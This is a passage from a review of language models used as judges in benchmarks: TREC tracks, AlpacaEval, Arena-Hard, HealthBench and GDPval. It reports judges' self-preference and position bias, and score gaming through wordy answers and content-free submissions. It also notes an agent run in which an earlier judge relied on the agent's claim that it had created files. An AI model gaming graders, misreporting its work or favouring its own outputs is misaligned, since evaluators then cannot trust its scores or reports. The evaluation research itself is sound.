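The model judge put both language models above the ideal order, which the researchers describe as a clear bias. But the comparison is circular on the human side too, because the ideal order copies the assessors' labels, mistakes included, and is bound to do well when those labels set the score. The reversal shows that each set of labels gives higher scores to rankings that resemble it, and it probably overstates how far the model judge is from the truth. Clarke's run is better evidence because it was a real entry made without access to the assessors' labels.

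The same study found no sign that the judge preferred machine-written text. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages that made up the ideal ranking, the ranking's score fell from 0.883 to 0.868, not a significant difference. In this experiment, the judge seemed to favour how language models choose passages rather than how they write.

Work by Meng and colleagues directly supports Soboroff's claim that searching and judging are the same task. They used re-rankers, the programs that re-sort a search engine's top results, as judges. The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of comparisons. They also showed self-preference, rating themselves highest and closely related re-rankers next.

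Knowing how the judge works may help developers even if they don't use the same model. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two answer-writing systems with similar designs. Depending on the measure, the system whose developers knew the evaluation method scored 16% to 100% higher than the other, which was built for a different track. The systems also differed in other ways, so knowledge of the method may not explain the whole gap.

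### Tests at later TREC tracks

Clarke and Dietz predicted that the correlation between human and model judgments would weaken as developers built evaluation models into their systems. The TREC 2025 RAG track offers an early check. Its organisers, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, replaced the single judge with a group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026). The models and the human assessors graded passages by how many parts of a long question each passage answered. The results cover 46 search runs on 22 questions.

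In the published nDCG@30 scores, the assessors and the models agree more closely on the top runs than they did in 2024. Both put the same runs in the top two, the top ten and the top 20. Calculated from these scores, τ is about 0.81 among those 20 runs, compared with 0.51 the year before. Among the top ten it is only 0.51, but the assessors' scores for any two runs that swapped places there differed by less than 0.02. With 22 questions, a gap that small is weak evidence that one system is better than the other.

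The predicted decline has not appeared in this track, though the two years are not directly comparable because the questions, the measure and the judges all changed. The judges also received a human-checked list of each question's parts, while the search systems received only the question. That extra information is close to the kind of advantage Soboroff had in mind, and it may have helped.

Individual labels still differed widely. In a separate task, teams submitted automatic grades on the same five-point scale, and the best matched the assessors' grades only 30% to 34% of the time.

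Model judges have done worse on written answers than on search results. Farzi and colleagues adapted UMBRELA's prompt to grade whole answers from the 2025 RAG track, using two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The resulting rankings had a τ of about 0.5 with the official ranking, and only 0.21 to 0.33 on a version of τ that gives more weight to the top systems. These were 2024 models with a prompt designed for single passages, so a stronger judge would probably do better. On a track about judging the trustworthiness of news, a simple formula based on keywords and length had a higher τ (0.53) than either model (0.40 and 0.43).

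The same experiment hints that a judge agrees more with official scores when a related model produced them. Qwen matched the official rankings slightly better than Llama on two tracks, but Llama did better on the third, where another Llama model had produced the official scores. The differences are small, but they show why parties choosing a judge need to know where the reference labels came from.

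TREC has no common model judge, and organisers choose one separately for each track. The proposal for TREC Auto-Judge, which became a track in 2026, warns that this can lead to inconsistent baselines and hidden biases. According to TREC's *Call for Participation*, teams submit labels from candidate judges before the official human grades are available, and the organisers then rank the judges against those grades. This gives each judge a new test on current systems, including any that now use models similar to the judge.

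The test still requires someone to pay for human grades. In its call for 2027 tracks, TREC (2026) says that NIST tries to support manual assessment for as many tracks as possible but cannot predict its resources so far ahead. Every proposal must therefore include a plan for assessing relevance without NIST's help.

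## Leaderboards with a fixed judge, and what happens when the judge changes

TREC's organisers choose a judge separately for each track, whereas chatbot developers have had something closer to a shared baseline in two public leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Each leaderboard specifies a fixed set of prompts, one reference model and one judge, and developers report their model's win rate against the reference model. Researchers still use both leaderboards in 2026, but with different judges, reference models and scoring rules, so two scores under the same name may not be comparable. Changing the judge usually preserves the broad order of strong and weak models, but it often changes close rankings and individual verdicts.

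### How the leaderboards work

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a reference model each answer every instruction, and a judge compares their answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference model and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions. The reference model scores 50% by definition.

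Comparing each new model with a single reference model keeps evaluation costs down, because the judge doesn't have to compare it with every other model on the leaderboard.

Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo score them on qualities such as specificity and complexity, and selected 500. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with those of a reference model, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, on a five-point scale. It was instructed to write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the other two, in a prompt that *SP^2DPO* (2026) reprints. Testing one model cost about $20.

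The paper's abstract reports a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings, based on Chatbot Arena's harder English prompts and after correcting both rankings for writing style. Without the correction, Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models had a Spearman coefficient of 0.93 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.80 with Chatbot Arena's general English ranking. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 70B, so many of the comparisons were easy.

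### The length correction in AlpacaEval 2

Developers could raise a model's AlpacaEval score by making its answers wordier. When Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and it fell to 22.9% when they asked for concise answers.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They first fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

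P(win) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + I)

M is the difference in quality between the two models, and I is how the particular instruction affects their chances. Δ is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. Because the tanh function flattens out, an answer that is already much longer than the other gains little from extra length. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the sum into a probability.

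The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability of winning over all instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose that for some instruction the other two terms, M and I, add up to −0.4 and a long answer adds 0.6. The formula then predicts a 55% chance of winning with the length term and 40% without it.

The length correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the increase). The evidence that it improved the ranking is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduced the advantage of wordy answers.

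The corrected score is still an estimate, since nobody asks the two models for answers of equal length. It may also take away credit for detail that readers would want. Developers can still influence the score somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths.

Arena-Hard later gained a similar correction, called style control, that also covers headings, lists and bold type. Without style control, telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. But such a formula can correct only for the features it includes. In 2024, researchers showed that submissions with no real content could score highly on leaderboards of this kind.

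### Judges and reference models in 2026

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). The reference model for the hard prompts is OpenAI's o3-mini. According to Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the official judge in the documentation is Google's Gemini 2.5 with style control, and GPT-4.1 is listed as an alternative. However, the code Yorke ran uses GPT-4.1 by default, so a researcher who doesn't change the settings may not get the official judge.

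*SPARD* (2026), a paper on training methods, changes more than the judge. It uses only the creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the reference model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) returns to the original prompts and reference model, GPT-4-0314, but uses newer judges.

| Version of Arena-Hard | Prompts | Judge | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | 500 hard prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
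| Official v2.0 (hard prompts) | 500 hard prompts | Gemini 2.5 | o3-mini |
| Yorke | 500 hard prompts from v2.0 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
| SPARD | Creative writing from v2.0 | GPT-4o | o1 |
| Ayyagari | 500 original prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models | GPT-4-0314 |

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) goes further and has a judge rate single answers from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language. A reader who sees an "Arena-Hard" score in a table of results therefore has to check the methods to know what it means. *SPARD* cites the original validation, a 98.6% correlation, in support of its own version, although Li, Chiang and colleagues measured it with different prompts, a different judge and a different reference model.

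More recently, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models in turn as the reference model for Arena-Hard v2.0. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the resulting rankings had an average Kendall coefficient of 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's, so they ordered about a quarter of model pairs differently. Part of the drop from 0.80 probably comes from comparing newer models, which are closer in quality, so it does not prove that judges have become worse.

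The reference model mattered about as much as the judge. Agreement with Chatbot Arena was lowest, at 0.32, when o3 was the reference, and highest, at 0.58, with Qwen3 32B. The best model in a group makes a poor reference because it wins too often. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. A middling model separates the others more often.

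Even with a good reference model, Arena-Hard is too small to compare closely matched models reliably. If one of two models does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a researcher needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference with 80% power. With o3-mini as the reference, about 61% of prompts separate a typical pair, so the researcher needs roughly 1,000 prompts in total. With o3 as the reference, the total is nearly 1,400.

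Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* keeps an archive of the original scores, GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models, with o1-mini from September 2024 in first place at 0.79. Researchers can still use these scores to compare those models with one another. But they can't add a 2026 model to the list by scoring it with Gemini 2.5 against o3-mini, because o3-mini is much harder to beat than GPT-4-0314, the original baseline.

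### Replacing the judge

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared upgrading to larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series (1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with upgrading to newer releases from the Chinese company MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). They kept the main prompt fixed and measured how often each judge matched reference labels on four datasets.

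| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, with deliberately misleading answers | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, general instructions | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

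Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. That step replaced a very small judge that did no better than chance, so it is weak evidence about upgrading a good one. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before it, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points. A test on a few hundred items could miss a real gain that small, but an evaluator who upgraded from M2 to M2.7 would have had no good evidence of an improvement.

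The second experiment measured position bias on LLMBar. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the four MiniMax judges' verdicts. The newest MiniMax judge, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four. LLMBar is a hard test, and the best judges in the 2026 audit changed only about 2% of their verdicts on JudgeBench. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a new release has less position bias than the old one.

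These results explain why a score from a new judge is hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot scored 48% last year and its successor scores 52% this year under a new judge. The successor may be better, but the new judge may also be more lenient, score a different style higher or make mistakes on different kinds of question. The program that extracts the verdicts may also handle the new judge's output differently. Yang, Hou and Yang call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

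An evaluator who has saved the old answers can remove much of the uncertainty about a score change by having the new judge score them. If last year's chatbot scores 53% under the new judge, the successor's four-point gain came from the change of judge, and the new judge rates the successor slightly lower. The old judge might rank the two differently, so the best check is to have both judges score both sets of answers.

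*OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out long tasks, reports a run whose score fell by 3.1 percentage points when the judge changed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the run 80.39% in March. By July that model was no longer available to the developers, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave the same run 77.27%. The new judge checked that files existed instead of relying on the agent's statement that it had created them, so in this case the lower score was probably more accurate. The developers infer that their final system, which scored 82.1% under the new judge, would have scored higher under the old one. This is plausible, but they measured the difference on an earlier run and can't test it on the final one.

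A stronger judge may also react differently to the same instructions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared three OpenAI judges on 120 labelled agent episodes. Adding the policy document that governed the agents' behaviour made little difference to GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, but GPT-5.6 Sol then failed 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes, up from 11. It also stopped passing agents that had committed to an action too early, but mostly because it now failed nearly every agent. An evaluator who tuned the prompt on the old judge would have to test it again on the new one.

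Changing a leaderboard's judge often changes many individual verdicts but has little effect on the overall score. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the score of the tested model, GPT-4.1 mini, moved by 0.18 points out of 100, but the result changed on 38% of the prompts. That was about twice as many as when Yorke repeated the test with GPT-4.1. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the result on 35% of prompts and lowered the score by about four points.

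How closely judges agree when ranking many models depends on the benchmark. Ayyagari had four judges rank ten models and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient. On AlpacaEval, which only three of the judges completed, the coefficient was between 0.87 and 0.96 for each pair of judges. On Arena-Hard it ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. The lowest value was for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, disagreed on about five pairs. A length limit cut off some of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have treated these differently, so complete answers might produce closer agreement.

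### Repeated runs with the same judge

Scores also vary between identical runs. Yorke fixed the version of GPT-4.1, set the temperature to zero and ran the same test three times in one day. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 against o3-mini, but on average 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie) from one run to the next. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

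A one-point change can still alter a model's rank when scores are close. In the same three runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models, because several models ranked near it scored within about two points of it.

How much a judge's verdicts vary between runs depends heavily on the model. Ayyagari ran each test ten times at temperature zero and calculated how often two runs disagreed on the same comparison. The rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% on both. Yorke's rate of 21.2% is higher partly because GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini were closely matched, whereas most of Ayyagari's comparisons were one-sided enough that the verdict never changed.

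Yagubyan defines the rate differently, as the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict, and reports an average of 13.6%. If eight of ten runs favour A and two favour B, that share is 20%, but 36% of the pairs of runs disagree. Yagubyan also left the temperature at its default of 1. Lowering it to zero cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

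The recommendation of 11 runs is an average over 29 questions. About half of these were so stable that three runs were enough, but for the other half, even 15 runs matched the 50-run verdict only 90% of the time. Yagubyan counts every departure from the majority as incorrect, but the majority verdict may be wrong. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of answers, but its scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275.

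Running the judge more times would improve most leaderboards only slightly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top five models were the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. Yet on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbours in its ranking were too close to separate, mainly because there were too few prompts, and even a perfectly repeatable judge would not have separated them. A developer who wants to know which of two similar chatbots is better will therefore usually learn more by spending the money on more prompts. Repeated runs are more useful to someone who acts on single verdicts, for example to decide which answers to use as training data.

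### Output format and grading scale

Changing a judge's prompt can make its verdicts more repeatable but also shift the scores. When Yorke's judge gave only a verdict, with no reasoning first, the share of prompts whose verdict changed between runs fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. But the tested model's score dropped by about four points, and ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. The shorter prompt also left out several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

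When judges give scores, the scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could express the same opinion on all three. Even so, the average human score and the average model score agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale.

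The best scale varied between tasks, and each task had only 25 items, so this is weak evidence for using 0–5 everywhere. The stronger finding is that the same model's ratings did not convert consistently from one scale to another on open-ended tasks such as summaries and chatbot answers. Some of that may be variation between runs, since the judges ran at temperature 1. Either way, an evaluator can't convert old scores out of 10 into scores out of 5 by halving them.

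Two judges may also use the same scale differently. On MT-Bench, the average scores that Ayyagari's judges gave to the same answers ranged from 7.64 out of 10 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 9.58 (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

### Silent updates and retired models

A leaderboard's organisers can save the reference model's answers and keep using them after the company withdraws the model, but every new entry needs new verdicts from the judge. A hosted judge is therefore the part of the procedure most likely to become unavailable.

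Model withdrawals already interfere with research. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. The judge used in *OneDayAgent* was unavailable within about four months.

Silent updates are harder to notice, but Yorke's data allow a rough check. In May and August 2026, Yorke ran the same test on GPT-4.1 under a general name that does not fix the version. About 19% of the outcomes differed, slightly fewer than between two runs of a fixed version on a single day in October. So there is no sign that OpenAI changed the judge in those three months. Evaluators need to measure this ordinary variation first, because otherwise they could easily mistake it for the effect of an update.

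### Self-preference and preference leakage

Judges may also favour particular candidates. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Ayyagari, showed that models recognise their own outputs and prefer them. Li, Chiang and colleagues found a mild version of this on the original Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did and Claude models lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the difference.

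A judge that ranks its own model first may be biased, or that model may be the best. Researchers need an outside standard, such as human votes or checked facts, to show that the preference is undeserved. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan attributes mainly to position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the A answers, while GPT-4o had written the others, so self-preference could explain part of the result.

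Several tests from 2026 compare judges from different companies. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look for factual errors in chess commentary by three models, including their own.

| Author of the commentary | Error rate according to GPT-5.4 | Error rate according to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% |

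Both judges ranked the models in the same order, and the paper concludes that its main comparison does not depend on the judge. That seems true of the order but not of the sizes of the gaps. Each judge found fewer errors in its own commentary than the other judge did, and Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 was 2 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge and almost 10 with Gemini as the judge. This can happen even if the judges don't recognise their own style, because a model that misreads a chess position may write a false comment about it and later, as the judge, mark it as correct.

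*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, found no such pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The three judges' scores for the same model differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points, about as much as the leading models differed from one another, so the change in rank may mean little. The result is still evidence against a general rule that judges favour related models.

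Ayyagari's results include one possible case of self-preference. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked itself above Qwen3 235B, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. But the judges may also have differed in how they scored answers cut short by the length limit. The three Claude judgments are not independent evidence, since the models may share the same preferences.

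Preference leakage, in which a judge favours models that learned from it or from a closely related model, is harder to detect. Organisers cannot tell from a chatbot's name, for example, whether its developer trained it on answers written by GPT-4.1. They can compare the judge's scores with those of a second judge from another company, but a difference would not show whether the first judge was too generous or the second too harsh. Organisers could look for leakage directly only if developers disclosed which models had written or graded their training data.

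## Benchmarks of medical and professional work graded by a model

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a model judge in place of ordinary chatbot users. In medicine, law and business, the judge replaces experts, who are expensive and often disagree. OpenAI published two benchmarks of this kind in 2025. In HealthBench, physicians write the marking criteria in advance, and a model checks whether an answer meets them. In GDPval, professionals compare whole pieces of work, and OpenAI offers a model grader as a cheaper approximation. Good graders agree with physicians on HealthBench roughly as well as physicians agree with one another, while the GDPval grader's agreement with professionals is about five percentage points lower than the professionals' agreement with one another. In 2026, independent testers rank new models on both benchmarks without human graders.

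### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, and the tested model writes the next reply in each. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for what a reply should contain or avoid. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful or unhelpful content. The grader, originally GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets it. A program then adds up the points and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

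Suppose a user describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm. The criteria might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining the warning signs and 4 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 8 for advising the user to wait until tomorrow. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance and asks when the pain began scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. A reply that asks when the pain began and explains the warning signs but advises waiting scores 2 out of 20, or 10%.

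Most criteria belong to a single conversation. Another 34, the consensus criteria, apply to many conversations.

### Agreement between the grader and physicians

OpenAI checked the grader on the consensus criteria. *MeditronFO*, a paper on training medical models, describes the test set, which contains 29,511 judgments on whether a reply met a criterion. Two to five physicians labelled each one.

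The measure of agreement is macro F1. For the label "met", let TP be the number of cases where the grader and the physician both chose it, FP the number where only the grader did, and FN the number where only the physician did. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The evaluator calculates macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that this gives both labels equal weight even when one is much more common. If physicians mark 80 of 100 criteria as met, a grader that marks every criterion as met has 80% raw agreement but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

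OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did on most of the benchmark's themes. *MeditronFO* (2026) reported a similar result for a newer open-weight grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B. Its agreement with physicians scored 0.698, while physicians' agreement with one another scored 0.672.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, found a less favourable result on 52 English cases from the same data. Its graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728. The sample is small, so the larger test is better evidence. Together, the two tests suggest that a good grader performs about as well as a typical physician, but not reliably better.

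Agreement between physicians is fairly low. In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.512. That agreement rate is close to the rate between people on MT-Bench, who had no physician-written criteria. Graders can still interpret a written criterion differently, for example over whether a brief mention of a warning sign counts as explaining it.

Researchers also have to decide how much agreement is enough. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared its grader with three senior physicians on 159 items. The grader passed if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. With only three physicians, the lower quartile lies between the lowest and middle scores, so a grader could pass while doing worse than two of them. Less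 data also makes the second condition easier to meet, because it widens the confidence interval. *LiveMedBench* (2026) used only two physicians and 50 cases for its own check.

### GDPval's comparisons by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work that is harder to reduce to a checklist. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations and take an expert about seven hours on average. One, from an audio technician's job, is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. OpenAI made 220 of them public.

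For these 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times, and three people graded each attempt against a human professional's work. The graders could sometimes guess the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

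Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which is worth about $86 at median wages. Making nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, would cost about $170,000 at that rate. Experts could reduce the cost by ranking several pieces of work in one sitting, but it would still be too high for most people who want to test a new model.

OpenAI therefore trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the professionals. It gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders with scores H and G is

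A = 1 − |H − G|

so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. The automated grader's average agreement with the professionals was 65.7%, and the professionals' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

Both figures overstate how well the graders agree because they include agreement by chance. Two graders who ignored the work would still agree at least 50% of the time on this measure if they both gave each verdict at the same rate. The professionals were about 21 points above that minimum and the automated grader about 16. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, which they considered less suitable for ordered scores, but weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha could have corrected for chance.

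The grader came closest to the professionals' level of agreement on models from companies other than OpenAI. It did worse on capable OpenAI models, which the researchers link to self-preference. Strong models are harder for any grader to assess because their work looks more like a professional's, but the grader's uneven performance across companies is a problem when comparing their models.

The agreement figures also leave out 12 tasks that the grader could not assess reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python code and had trouble with sounds other than speech. OpenAI still recommends human experts and does not consider the automated grader a full substitute for them.

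A model grader that matched the professionals' choices perfectly would still not show how serious a failure was, because a win rate counts a slightly worse presentation and a dangerous diagnosis as the same loss. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. They also thought GPT-5's work was better in 23% of the comparisons they reviewed.

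### Who grades new models in 2026

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. The first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In the current version, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, two models attempt the same task, and one judge drawn from a panel of three compares their work without knowing which model produced which. The results become Elo ratings, where a larger lead means a higher chance of winning a comparison.

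Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of at least 25 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a 10-point lead means a 51% chance of winning a comparison, so the three are effectively tied.

These ratings compare models with one another, whereas OpenAI's graders in the original benchmark compared each model with a professional. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a model does the job as well as a person. OpenAI's 65.7% figure is also weak evidence of how accurate the new panel is, because it describes a different grader.

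Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, which helps keep scores comparable over time. It uses GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations. Other researchers choose their own graders, and *MeditronFO* shows how much that choice affects scores. The table gives scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model at its lowest reasoning setting.

| Grader | All conversations | Hard subset | Consensus criteria |
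|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, as reported by OpenAI | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

OpenAI scored a separate set of replies from the same model, so differences between the replies could explain part of the difference in the first row. But Gemma and Qwen graded identical replies and still differed by almost 16 points on the hard subset. All three graders used the same criteria, which physicians had written.

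Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria for specific conversations but stricter on the consensus criteria, so no single correction would convert one grader's scores into the other's. OpenAI's test set has physicians' labels only for the consensus criteria, so it can't show which grader was right about the conversation-specific ones.

Length is another source of incompatible scores. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so researchers now subtract a penalty:

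adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

Here s is the original score as a fraction, ℓ is the reply's length in characters, and c sets the size of the penalty. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the adjustment reversed the ranking of two models on the hard subset. The published lengths imply that KMed-31B originally scored about 42% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39%, compared with 25% and 41% after the adjustment. Length-adjusted scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the size of the penalty varies. The report subtracted 3.9 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, while *MeditronFO* subtracted 1.5 on the same subset.

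### What a rubric changes

With a rubric, experts decide in advance what a good reply must contain, and the judge only checks for it. For example, it can check whether a reply tells a user with spreading chest pain to call an ambulance without having to determine that the symptom is an emergency. The prompt contains only one answer, so there is no position bias between answers. The judge's stylistic preferences should also matter less, and a physician can inspect each verdict separately.

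The experts who write the criteria cannot anticipate every mistake. If a reply recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug and no criterion mentions the dose, the grader has no basis for deducting points. Such gaps become more likely as models give longer and more varied answers, because the experts wrote the criteria before seeing those answers.

Some graders also lack the material needed to detect such errors. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the document. The judge can check that an answer states a particular figure, but can't check the answer's other figures against the source.

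The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA partly solves this problem. Its judges apply the rubric, and a separate check compares the work with the source documents. Any material invention reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every criterion. The check catches invented facts that no criterion mentions, but not bad advice that is consistent with the documents.

Rubrics also give developers an incentive to train a model to mention everything a physician might have listed, whether or not the user needs it, because this can raise its score. The length penalty weakens this incentive, but it also penalises long replies that are useful.

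Finally, the grader can misread a criterion, and the criterion can be wrong or out of date. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a test based on Greek bar exams, tries to reduce misreading by marking the passages that a grader should look for in each answer. It still tests its model graders against experts rather than assuming that a detailed rubric makes them reliable.

### Evidence from healthcare research

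The broadest evidence on language models as judges in medicine comes from the May 2026 review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, which covers 134 studies published up to February 2026. OpenAI models served as judges in 67% of them. The reviewers recorded whether each study had compared its judge with human experts, but they do not report how many had. They summarise results for the three most common measures of agreement.

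| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures come from at most 36 of the 134 studies, and fewer if any study appears twice. Some of the others may have checked their judges with different measures. Researchers may be more willing to publish a comparison when their judge does well, which would make the medians too high.

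The rows describe different studies, so they are not directly comparable. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.78 requires 89% raw agreement, above the median in the first row. The studies that reported kappa probably had easier tasks or better judges.

Agreement was higher when the judge had a narrow question to answer. It reached 0.89 for checks of individual facts in hospital records, across 13,290 statements, and 0.73 for ratings of mental-health counselling. Agreement can also fall sharply when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

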